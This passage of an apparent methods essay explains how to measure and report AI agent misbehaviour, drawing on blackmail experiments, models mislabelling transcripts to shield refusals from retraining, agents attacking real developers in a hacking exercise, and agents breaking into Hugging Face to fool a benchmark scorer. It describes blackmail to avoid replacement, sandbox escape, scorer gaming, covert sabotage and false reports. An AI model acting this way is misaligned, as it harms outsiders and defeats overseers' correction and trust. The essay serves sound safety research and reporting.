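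Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, has more controls than either. Sixteen models played Alex, an agent that reads a fictional company's email and can send messages without approval. Alex learns that an executive called Kyle is having an affair and, in the main version, that Kyle will replace Alex that afternoon.

Anthropic varied whether the model faced a goal conflict and whether it faced a threat of replacement. In versions with a goal conflict, the system prompt gave the model a goal, such as serving American interests, and the emails showed the company moving away from that goal. In versions with a replacement threat, the emails announced that a new model would replace it. Most of the rates come from 100 runs per model.

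| Model | Blackmail, with goal conflict and replacement | Blackmail, with replacement only | Leaking secrets, with goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |

GPT-4.1 stopped blackmailing when it had no assigned goal to defend, whereas Claude Opus 4 kept doing so almost as often. A headline about "AI models" blackmailing people to survive would therefore fit Opus 4 much better than GPT-4.1. The last column covers a different act, handing defence blueprints to a rival company, so its figures can't be subtracted from the others.

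When Anthropic removed both the goal conflict and the threat, no model blackmailed anyone, and one model leaked a document in one of 100 runs. So these models don't blackmail people whenever they come across a secret, but they may still do so occasionally. A model that blackmailed in 3% of such runs would have about a one in twenty chance of producing no blackmail in 100.

Anthropic also tried forbidding the behaviour by adding three rules to the system prompt, including one against using personal affairs as leverage. Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%, and its rate of leaking secrets fell from 96% to 75%. The runs in which it still blackmailed are the most informative in the study, because the model broke an explicit rule in each. But the system prompt still contained the assigned goal, and the added rules didn't specify whether they took priority over it. DeepMind's reply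 to Palisade shows how much specifying the priority can matter.

The largest gap is the lack of an honest alternative. Anthropic's prompts implied that employees had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the board could not be reached and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. Anthropic writes that models preferred ethical routes when they had them, but its main text gives no rate for a version that offered one. The study therefore shows what models did when blackmail looked like the only way to succeed. The newsletter agent was in a similar position when it logged in as its absent editor.

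The versions also differ in several ways, because removing the goal conflict meant deleting the model's goal, changing the company's plans and describing the new model as having the same priorities. Any of these changes could have caused the drop from 80% to zero in GPT-4.1. In a separate test, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals and found leak rates from 2% to 84%, so the rate depends heavily on the choice of goal.

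Anthropic says its research "in no way suggested" that models have a penchant for blackmailing people spontaneously. Elsewhere in the same post, it writes of one run that the model's calculation "emerged entirely from its own reasoning about its goals". The first description is the better one to quote, because Anthropic had supplied the main goal and the secret that made blackmail possible, and had closed off the model's other options.

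### The 2026 successor

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in newer models in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, and one of their experiments has an unusually clean control. They asked other models to label 18 transcripts as compliant or non-compliant with the operator. In every transcript, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction, for example to help maintain a surveillance system, so the correct label was always non-compliant.

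The researchers kept the transcripts the same and changed one sentence about how the labels would be used. In the standard version, developers would use transcripts labelled non-compliant to train future models out of the behaviour they showed. In the reversed version, developers would use those labelled compliant for this instead. A third version left the sentence out. Each model made 90 judgements per version.

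In the standard version, where the right label would have trained refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86% of the time. Its error rate was 17% in the reversed version and 28% without the sentence. Claude Opus 4.8's error rate was 74% in the standard version and 3% in the reversed one. Misreading the transcripts can't alone explain these differences, because the transcripts were the same in each version.

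Some of the errors came from a vague definition of non-compliance. When the researchers specified that any refusal counts as non-compliant, even an ethical one, Mythos Preview's error rate in the standard version fell to 7%. But in 76% of those calls it returned no usable label, mostly because it declined to give one. The researchers consider it legitimate for a model to decline, and they then added an official option to do so. Even with that option, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 17% of the time under the original definition.

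This comes closer than the blackmail study to a case where nobody gives the agent its unwanted goal. The operator asked only for a label, and the inclination to protect refusals presumably came from training. However, the researchers created the opportunity to act on it by announcing what the label would do. They also chose transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, so GPT-5.5's much lower error rate of 11% doesn't show that it would be more reliable on other issues.

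### Rerunning the UK incident

The same approach works on a real incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) cut off the record of the worst run in AISI's hacking exercise just before the agent submitted its malicious code. They replaced the conversation so far with a summary, as the scaffolding does in long runs, and edited that summary. Mythos 5 then continued for up to 50 turns with simulated tool results, so nothing reached the internet.

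The researchers applied up to 16 edits. Some removed details that had made the maintainer look like part of the exercise, and others added that the attack would affect real people and that the maintainer was not an authorised target. With all 16 edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers asked it separately whether the attack was harmful and out of scope, it already said yes more often than not with about four edits.

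The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", with an instruction to undo anything already done to the maintainers. Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs. Those three runs are concerning, as the researchers say, but the other 22 are just as important for judging what the instructions caused, because they show that an express ban stopped most of the attacks when a great deal of information about the target had stopped none.

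In August, Schneier concluded from the published prompt that the models had found loopholes in the rules. The later runs only partly support this. Closing the loophole usually stopped the behaviour, but if the model had only been exploiting a gap in its instructions, it should have stopped in all 25 runs once the gap was closed, and arguably as soon as it read that the maintainer was out of scope.

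The three runs support only limited conclusions. The ban was in a summary of the model's own work that still listed the attack among the next steps, so the model was reading contradictory text. People usually put such limits in the system prompt or the task prompt. The runs also began after the agent had posted a malicious bug report, so they test only whether Mythos 5 would stop an attack already under way.

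Järviniemi and colleagues don't describe any version that removed the advice not to give up. They also didn't compare the wrong task prompt with the right one. How much the advice or the wrong prompt contributed to the incident is still unknown.

Another test keeps the instructions and changes the model. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges, each starting with an account of earlier failed attempts. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. A randomly chosen example of the starting prompt includes the same advice not to give up, so that advice does not make every model attack outsiders. The newest Claude models may have behaved better partly because they more often suspected that their alignment was being tested.

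### What to report about frequency

A rate needs the number of runs attempted as well as the number that showed the behaviour. "Attempted" can mean all runs or only those in which the agent tried the task. When UK AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts from an earlier set of hacking tasks, it found that one model had kept refusing instead of engaging with the task in at least 30% of its runs. If an agent refuses in 30 of 100 runs and misbehaves in 7, the rate can correctly be given as 7% of all runs or 10% of the runs in which it tried.

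Technical limits also affect the measured rates. Lynch and colleagues first found that Opus 4.8 mislabelled 50% of the time. The rate rose to 74% when they gave it more room to reason, because the old limit had cut off some answers before the label. In the simulated hacking challenges, the same model ran out of room in 153 of 200 runs, so its 8% rate there may also be too low.

The account should define the behaviour and identify who or what counted it. Lynch and colleagues describe Claude Opus 4.5, blocked from contacting outsiders, coaching an employee to leak a safety concern. Their chart for that scenario shows Opus 4.5 leaking in 0 of 20 runs. The chart counts only leaks by the model itself, because the researchers had no reliable automatic way to score coaching. Another model, GPT-5.5, counted the leaks, and the error bars don't account for any mistakes it made.

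Writers should also report how many versions of the scenario they tried first. Lynch and colleagues disclose that earlier versions of the leaking scenario, with a more active employee, produced more leaks from Opus 4.5. In 2025, Anthropic revised its prompts repeatedly to make harmful behaviour more likely in two Claude models, but its post doesn't give the number of revisions.

The number of versions tried matters because testing many versions can produce a high rate by luck alone. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs under every version of a scenario, and a researcher tries 30 versions with 20 runs each. There is about a 73% chance that at least one version will show the behaviour in 5 or more of its 20 runs. Publishing only that version would make a 10% rate look like 25% or more. Researchers can correct for this by running the chosen version again from scratch and reporting only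 the new count. This removes the effect of luck in the search, but the result still describes a scenario chosen for being provocative.

Finally, readers need to know how the writer chose the transcripts. Järviniemi and colleagues are careful to label most of their reasoning excerpts as cherry-picked for clarity from a few random examples that their classifier had flagged, and they say that they drew the examples in one appendix at random from the flagged responses. Lynch and colleagues open each case study with the clearest transcript they found, but they publish the rest too.

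Choosing transcripts at random lets a reader estimate how common a behaviour could be even if the writer never saw it. If someone reads 60 transcripts chosen at random from several thousand and none shows a certain behaviour, they can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about 5% of the full set. They can't conclude this if the 60 were chosen because they looked interesting. UK AISI lists the lack of random sampling among the weaknesses of its own review.

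### Working out the UK rates

AISI gives enough detail to calculate rates for its hacking exercise, which had 122 runs. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. There were none in the remaining 44 runs.

Small samples need a margin of error. The Wilson interval is a standard choice for proportions, and it behaves sensibly when the count is close to zero. If p is the observed share, n the number of runs and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval runs between the two values of

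(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Across all runs, p is 10/122, or 0.082. The formula gives 0.095 ± 0.050, or about 4.5% to 14.4%. The simpler textbook formula would put Sol's lower limit below zero, which is impossible for a proportion.

| Models | Runs with unsanctioned actions | All runs | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 10 | 122 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |
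| Mythos 5 | 9 | 43 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 35 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| The other five | 0 | 44 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |

The combined figure of 8.2% is the least useful, because it depends on how often AISI ran each model. If all seven models had been run equally often at the rates in the table, the total would have been about 3.4%. The difference between Mythos 5 and Sol is probably real. If the two were equally prone to the behaviour, an exact test puts the chance of a gap this large in either direction at about 2%, assuming the runs were independent and the conditions alike.

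The run is a better unit than the action for measuring how often the behaviour happened, because actions in the same run can depend on each other. Seven of the 19 actions came from the single worst run, according to a reader's summary of the technical report on Schneier's blog. Once that agent had decided to get its code into the project, it needed an account, an email address and a way to persuade the maintainers. An agent that made the first decision was much more likely to take the other steps, so it would be wrong to divide the 19 actions by 122 and report a rate of 16%. The action count is still useful for describing how far an agent went.

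Even the runs were not fully independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left on GitHub. Some runs also had the wrong task prompt. The Wilson formula assumes that runs don't affect each other and that each has the same chance of showing the behaviour, so the true uncertainty is larger than the table shows.

The simulated challenges have a milder form of the same problem. Mythos 5's 60% comes from 500 runs, made up of five attempts at each of 100 scenarios. Treating all the runs as independent gives an interval of 56% to 64%. If the five attempts at a scenario always turned out alike, there would be only 100 independent results, and the interval would widen to between 50% and 69%. The right interval is somewhere between the two.

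These figures aren't rates for ordinary use, because AISI assigned a hacking task and deliberately removed several of the usual barriers. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. The rates also varied too much between the hacking exercises to be applied to tasks such as sorting invoices. Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in 21% of runs in the original exercise and 60% of runs in the simulated challenges. When the researchers resumed the worst run, the model continued in every run with the 16 edits and in 12% of runs when the ban was added.

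Collections of incidents can't supply the missing rate either. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) examined 22 incidents, of which only one occurred in deployment and the rest came from evaluations, internal tests or training. This split doesn't show that ordinary use is safer, because researchers read test transcripts far more closely than anyone reads everyday sessions, and nobody has counted how many everyday sessions went without incident.

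## Reporting the agent's reasoning and judging intent

A rate shows how often an agent did something but not why, so most accounts explain the behaviour by quoting the agent's chain of thought, which seems to give the motive in the agent's own words. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately on hacking exercises joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) quotes one agent's reasoning that an "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope". The agent then wrote that its task was impossible, that its peers were taking part and that it should continue.

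If an agent writes down a limit in its chain of thought, that is good evidence that it had noticed the limit, but weaker evidence of why it went on anyway. The model generates its chain of thought just as it generates its emails, and that text can omit what mattered or include a reason that made no difference. It is even harder to draw conclusions from what is missing, because an agent that never mentions a rule may have overlooked it or may have taken it into account without writing about it.

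### Raw, summarised and paraphrased reasoning

Raw reasoning is the text exactly as the model generated it. Companies often give outside users only a summary, and investigators who have read the raw text may publish a paraphrase. All three can be in the first person, so readers may not be able to tell them apart unless the writer labels them.

Wijk and colleagues label their snippets of the agent's reasoning unusually well. OpenAI let them publish only thirty raw snippets, so they paraphrased others and put those in curly braces. They used angle brackets where they weren't sure what the agent meant, and they say that any bold type is their own. The paraphrases differ in tone from the raw snippets. One raw snippet begins "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", while paraphrases of similar moments begin with the label "[Excitement]".

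When a summary of an agent's reasoning leaves out a doubt, that matters more than when it leaves out an outburst. Suppose an agent's raw text is "wait a bit so it looks independent? or just post". A summary might turn this into "I will wait so that the review looks independent", which presents a possibility the agent had raised as a plan.

This affects two widely quoted lines from AISI's hacking exercise. According to a comparison by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, AISI had only the provider's summaries of the agents' reasoning, and warned that these may be less faithful than the original. The diagram Willison reproduces labels one line, the agent's plan to delay its fake review, as summarised reasoning. But iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* presents the other, about whether GitHub was real, as what "the agent noted". Neither line is safe to quote as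 the agent's exact words. The evidence for the fake review doesn't depend on the summaries, because the agent posted the review in public.

Readers also need to know how much the writer left out and who chose the excerpts. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, mostly very long, and relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to search them for interesting passages. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they worry that its selection was too charitable. In one case, a second copy flagged the first's account as overstating how concerning an agent's behaviour was. The investigators checked what they could by hand and disclosed all of this, which is much more useful than presenting striking quotations with no explanation.

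### How faithful the reasoning is

Lynch and colleagues treat reasoning text cautiously, citing research from 2023 and 2025 suggesting that it may not reflect what drives a model. Anthropic's later assessment of its 2026 hacking incidents contains some of the most detailed evidence so far. Claude Mythos 5 wrote throughout its run that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic tested whether that belief explained the attack.

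Anthropic first showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the run separately and asked whether it came from a real system. They rated 79% of the results as probably real. During the run, the model had clearly labelled a result as real only three times, or after about 1% of its actions. After 72% of actions, it attributed the result to the simulation, and after the rest it didn't address the question. Some of the gap may arise because Anthropic asked the copies directly and nobody had asked the original. But that is unlikely to explain all of it, because the original usually did take a position and was usually wrong.

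Anthropic then replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing its malicious package, and added signs that the internet was real. In 88% of these replays, the model wrote that its target might be real, up from about 11% without the signs. Yet it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays with or without them. If its belief in the simulation had been the main thing permitting the attack, weakening that belief should have made the attack rarer. The model stopped uploading the package by the original route only when a line stated unambiguously that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

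The internal research model, by contrast, backed off in every replay when Anthropic inserted a sentence into its reasoning asserting that the environment was real. It backed off in 14% of replays after a neutral sentence, and in none after a sentence asserting that the environment was a simulation. So the reasoning text can affect what a model does next, but it may not include everything that does, and readers can't discount every model's reasoning text by the same amount.

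An agent's answers about its behaviour afterwards can depend on how the question is asked. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time. An account that quotes an agent's explanation should therefore include the question.

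Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, these tools produced a description suggesting that the environment was real. The tools' descriptions can be false, so Anthropic treats this as weak evidence. The replays are more persuasive because they compare the model's behaviour under different conditions.

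### A definition of intent that can be tested

Under the definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), an agent intends an outcome, roughly, if it would have acted differently had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If the insurer had been going to pay anyway, he would have left the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. He would still have started the fire if the car had been going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy it. Bob is still to blame for the car, but the definition covers only what he was trying to achieve.

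Suppose an agent needs a manager to approve a payment. The manager approves payments only after the legal department has signed off, which it hasn't done. The agent tells the manager that the legal department has signed off, so the manager approves the payment and cancels the legal review.

Suppose that the approval is worth 10 to the agent, that sending a false message costs it 1, and that an honest message would get no approval. The false message is then worth 9 and the honest one 0. In simplified form, the agent intended an outcome if

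E[U | false message] ≤ E[U | honest message, outcome secured]

where U is the value to the agent and E means the expected value. The left-hand side is 9.

| Outcome secured in advance | Value of the honest message | Did the agent intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| The manager approves the payment | 10 | Yes |
| The manager believes that legal has signed off | 10 | Yes, as a means to the approval |
| The manager cancels the legal review | 0 | No, it was a side-effect |

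The middle row makes this deception, because the agent needed the manager to believe something false. Sometimes an agent has several reasons, none of them enough alone, so the full definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that would make the alternative at least as good. Using the smallest set also excludes side effects.

Nobody can look up these values for a real agent, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which a tester guarantees the outcome in advance and sees whether the agent's behaviour changes. For the payment agent, that could mean 50 ordinary runs and 50 in which the approval is already in its inbox. If it sends the false message in 40 of the ordinary runs but only 2 of the runs with the approval, it was lying to get the approval. If it sends the message in 40 runs of each kind, there must be another explanation, and it may have mistaken some other document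 for the legal department's approval.

Ward and colleagues applied this test to GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had intended its first answer to get the user help.

The test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, this means GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have made GPT-4 realise what the text was about, or made it more cautious. A tester therefore needs another control, with similar wording that doesn't secure the outcome. For the payment agent, this could be an email that mentions approvals but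 doesn't grant one.

The labelling experiment by Lynch and colleagues comes close to this test, since Claude Opus 4.8 almost stopped mislabelling transcripts once an honest label no longer threatened refusals. The reversed version went a little further than Ward's test by also making the wrong label a threat to refusals. The result is still strong evidence that the model mislabelled transcripts to protect refusals.

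An agent can intend an outcome even when someone else gave it the goal. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", and it stopped steering the conversation once the user had said the word. GPT-4 passes the test for intent, even though it was following an instruction.

Writers often assert intent without any such test. Lynch and colleagues write that MJ Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh "to coerce him into reversing the decision" about its code. That may be right, but the agent also had instructions to blog often and not to back down. With those instructions, it might have published the post even if someone had already accepted the code, and nobody has reported testing this.

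### Is the model only playing a role?

Some researchers would avoid the word "intended" altogether. Ward and colleagues cite Murray Shanahan, who warned in 2022 against describing language models with words such as "believes", "knows" and "intends". One form of this worry is that models play roles. They learn from human writing, including thrillers and stories about rogue machines, and can continue any of it. A model that writes "I should cover this up" may therefore be producing a line that suits a character without wanting to hide anything, just as an actor can play Macbeth without wanting the Scottish throne.

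Functionalists reply that a mental term describes what a state does, whatever the system is made of. On this view, something in the payment agent functions as an intention if it tracks what the manager believes, selects messages that change those beliefs and stops once the approval arrives. An agent that plays an embezzler the way an actor plays Macbeth still moves real money if it has access to a bank account.

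The functionalist reply is convincing for a single run, but its standard is easy to meet. A thermostat also stops heating once the room is warm, and Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems. That standard is also unrelated to whether the agent experiences anything.

The role-play objection is much stronger when a report generalises from one run to the model. If a personality file led the agent to act as an embezzler, a different file might prevent that behaviour. A report can therefore be right that "in this run, the agent lied to get the approval" but wrong to conclude that "this model is a liar". A tester can find out how far the behaviour extends by giving the agent a different role with the same opportunity.

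### Did the agent think the people were real?

An agent can intend to deceive someone it believes is fictional, so a report needs separate evidence of what the agent knew. Ward and colleagues borrow an example from philosophy in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but did not intend to kill him that way, because he did not know who the pedestrian was.

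AISI describes its evidence on this point as "a mixed picture". In a passage iTnews quotes, the agent thought it more likely that GitHub was "genuinely real". Yet it apparently concluded that the developers were part of the evaluation. These beliefs are compatible, since a test designer could put a staged project on a real website.

The cover-up doesn't settle the question either. After a user identified the malware, the agent replaced it with a different version and claimed to have fixed a mistake. It understood that its readers could be misled, but an agent in an exercise might also try to mislead scripted opponents. Summarised reasoning doesn't help much in deciding between these explanations, because a summary can leave out a passing doubt or make it look like a firm belief.

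Anthropic had the full reasoning for its July review and still drew a conclusion that it later withdrew. Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. Anthropic concluded that the model believed this. It later questioned paused copies of the run. In copies paused shortly after the model had committed to its plan, up to 88% of the answers acknowledged that real systems might be affected. By the time the model published the package, almost none did. The model could apparently recognise the risk when it made the decision, but someone who read only its reasoning from when it published the package would not have guessed this.

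Asking only whether the agent thought its target was real can also be misleading. Anthropic questioned Claude Opus 4.7 at various points during its attack on a real company. The model answered that the company was real 89% of the time, and that it was authorised to access the system 75% of the time. It most often explained that the company had made an arrangement with the organisers. In replays, adding a record that the business had existed for years hardly changed how often the model interacted with the company's system (69% before, 67% after). Adding a banner stating that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and most of the remaining interactions involved only reading. A report that the model knew the company was real would be accurate, but it would omit the model's belief that it had permission, on which the attack seems to have depended.

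Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, makes these judgements even harder. An agent that thinks it is in a test may behave better than usual because it expects to be watched, or worse because it believes nobody can get hurt. In one version of Anthropic's 2025 blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of the runs where it said it was in a test. In the 2026 hacking incidents, by contrast, Mythos 5 attacked while writing that everything was simulated.

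Sometimes there is no clear relationship between a model's suspicion that it is being tested and its behaviour. In another experiment by Lynch and colleagues, a simulated research team had overruled Gemini 3.1 Pro's objections to a training method. The model secretly interfered with the work in 11 of 20 runs. It wrote that it suspected a test in 12 runs, and interfered secretly in 7 of those and in 4 of the other 8. Twenty runs are too few to show whether the suspicion made any difference. The count also misses any suspicions the model didn't write down.

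If AISI's agent thought that the developers were part of a test, its deception is weaker evidence of how it would treat people it knew to be real. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, its newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were right, the experiment cannot show whether they had recognised the simulation or would have said the same on the real internet.

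### Checking the record

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of some of the 2026 transcripts, so an account should say how its records were checked. Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to find out which records can be edited. When an agent needs write access to a system that may later provide evidence, the firm advises them to consider independent logs that nobody can alter. If the agent could have changed the only record, the account should say so.

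### Choosing the verb

A writer can avoid many of these problems by choosing a verb that the evidence supports.

| Verb | What it asserts | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Produced | The text or command came from the model | The original output or tool call, in a record that someone has checked |
| Chose | The agent took this route when it could have taken another | The full instructions, and a workable alternative that the agent could have found |
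| Knew | The agent had registered the relevant fact | The fact in its input, and answers or actions that change when the fact does |
| Intended | The agent acted in order to bring about the outcome | Comparison runs in which the act becomes rarer once the outcome is secure |
| Concealed | The agent deliberately kept a fact from someone | What it did, next to what it told that person, with evidence that the omission was deliberate and any instruction to keep the fact secret |

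"Wrote that it believed" is a useful alternative to "believed" when the reasoning text is the only evidence. Supporting the word "intended" usually requires an experiment, so a journalist or user with a single transcript can rarely justify using it. They could instead write that the act "would have helped the agent to" reach its goal.

A report that says an agent "concealed" something should also say from whom or what. In the clearest of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs, the model reasoned that it should "intervene subtly", replaced the experiment's data with zeros and reported a successful run. It concealed the change from the team, admitting it only when the simulated project lead asked direct questions. In the Hugging Face attack, Wijk and colleagues found that agents often reasoned about evading automated checks but very rarely about hiding from people. Writing that those agents "concealed their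 actions" would suggest to most readers that they had been hiding from people.

A writer who has only the log of the payment agent's run can say at most that the agent sent the manager a false message about the legal department. If the instructions left the agent free to wait for the legal department, the writer can say that it chose to send the message. If the agent's input also showed that the department had not signed off, and the agent did not send the message in runs where the manager's approval was already in its inbox, the writer can say that it lied to get the approval.

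## Withheld prompts, redactions and outside review

Much of the evidence an account needs is in records that someone has reason to keep private. The payment agent's log might include suppliers' bank details, and the company that deployed the agent may have spent months refining the system prompt. Readers who notice a gap can't tell whether it is justified or merely convenient unless the writer explains what is missing and why.

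### Good reasons for leaving something out

The most serious reason to withhold material is the risk of misuse. A prompt that bypassed an agent's safety training, or the transcript of a successful break-in, could serve as instructions for the next attacker. Delaying publication often solves this. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), who present a large set of hacking tasks for AI agents in *ExploitGym*, promise to withhold any new attack technique their tests reveal until a fix exists or the customary 90 days have passed. Delay works less well for a prompt that works on many models, because no single fix removes the danger. In that case the writer can describe the trick in a sentence ("the user claimed to be a security tester") and leave out the exact wording.

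A transcript contains whatever the agent read, including messages from people who had nothing to do with the incident. Privacy is therefore a good reason to remove names, but it rarely justifies removing events. OpenAI's technical report on the attack described below calls one affected company "Organization 1", and readers can still follow what the agents did there.

Companies also have trade secrets to protect. A rule requiring them to publish everything they found would most hurt those that investigate most thoroughly, because they would reveal the most to competitors. Companies can often replace a secret with a general description. Wijk and colleagues, for example, write "[large budget]" or "[small budget]" where an agent's message gave the exact amount of work it had left. Readers can still tell which agents had enough budget left to take risks.

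Publishing a test can spoil it, because later models may learn the answers in training and agents with internet access can look them up. In the Hugging Face case, agents used the benchmark's published paper and code to work out the correct answers. A company can let investigators check the test privately, then publish the material once it retires the test.

Finally, gathering every record takes time, and other potential victims need a warning immediately. A company can therefore publish what it knows in a short account labelled as preliminary, but it should fill in the gaps later.

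Ezell and colleagues propose putting the basic facts about tools in the public report and keeping the details for investigators. The same division suits a prompt. The report can quote the sentences that most encouraged and most discouraged the act and describe the rest, while the developer keeps the full, dated text. But this protects the public only if an investigator asks for the text and can report what they find.

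### Six weeks of explanations

The attack on Hugging Face shows how much an account can change as more records come out. Hugging Face cut off the intruder on 13 July 2026, and on 16 July it disclosed that an AI agent had compromised its systems. OpenAI did not yet know that the agent was its own, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

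OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after one of its own security alerts, and admitted responsibility in its first post the next day. OpenAI (2026) said it had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger "pre-release model" on hacking tasks, with reduced safeguards, and that the models had broken out of the test environment and into Hugging Face "to obtain test solutions". On 22 July, Willison summarised this as cheating on the test "by stealing the answers", which was a fair reading of the post.

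OpenAI said in an update on 28 July that the stronger model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release, and that agents had also used accounts on four other services. The next day, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that an agent had reached a system tied to CyberGym, the project behind the benchmark in OpenAI's test. Hugging Face published its own technical account the same day. On 5 August, OpenAI told a security conference that its agents had been leaving each other messages since May.

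The July update also included an assurance that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. The technical report of 26 August discloses that on 19 July, agents running a different internal model regained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. That model came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next model, although OpenAI says the two had different later training and that it did not intend to release this one either. The assurance was still accurate, but readers could have wrongly taken it to cover everything the agents had done that month.

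The technical report also disclosed warning signs that OpenAI had missed. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a test run in which agents were doing the same, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The July post had mentioned only that OpenAI's security team discovered the activity internally.

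Hugging Face published its warning three days after it cut off the intruder, and the fullest explanation followed six weeks later. It seems reasonable to warn first and explain fully later. OpenAI dated its updates and put them at the top of the July post. But it left the original explanation of the motive unchanged below them, and in the 26 August update it linked to the new findings without saying that the explanation had changed.

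### From stealing answers to fooling the scorer

The benchmark, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to turn that flaw into a working attack and retrieve a flag. In the published version, a captured flag counts as a success only if a second AI system reads the transcript and finds that the agent used the intended flaw. When Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, it captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted as successes.

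In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 found a shared message board, and some 700 of those took part in the attack. According to Wijk and colleagues, within hours of the board's first message the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. This was more than a day before they found working Hugging Face credentials, so they could already produce the answers they were supposedly going to steal.

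The agents lacked a way to make the answers look legitimate. Many had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so an agent could have passed by just submitting its flag.

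The evidence suggests that the agents joined the attack mainly, but not only, because they were interested in the scorer. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the attack's busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 an interest in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. The AI systems labelled the scorer as the primary motive for about 60% of the agents and finding solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to inspect the labels carefully, and they consider the two motives hard to separate because another agent's record could contain both a solution and clues about the scoring.

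Other accounts published on 26 August were more one-sided, in opposite directions. Forlini (2026) wrote in Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the agents were not after the exam's answers, which is too strong if nearly a third were mainly looking for solutions or earlier attempts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver", though it then explains that most agents already had the correct flag and were worried about the grader.

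The difference affects how to fix the behaviour and how serious it is. If the agents had wanted only the answers, OpenAI could have prevented much of the trouble by hiding them better. Agents that already have the answers and break into a company to learn how to fool an examiner are attempting a more elaborate deception, even if they believe the examiner is a machine. The agents were mostly hiding from the scorer rather than people, although Forlini calls the attack a "cover up".

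Many agents also had no honest way to succeed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A never-solved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that had been solved. A task that has never been solved may still be possible. Wijk and colleagues put the share of impossible tasks at 30–40%, an estimate they attribute to the benchmark's authors, whereas the ExploitGym paper says only that some of the flaws may not be exploitable.

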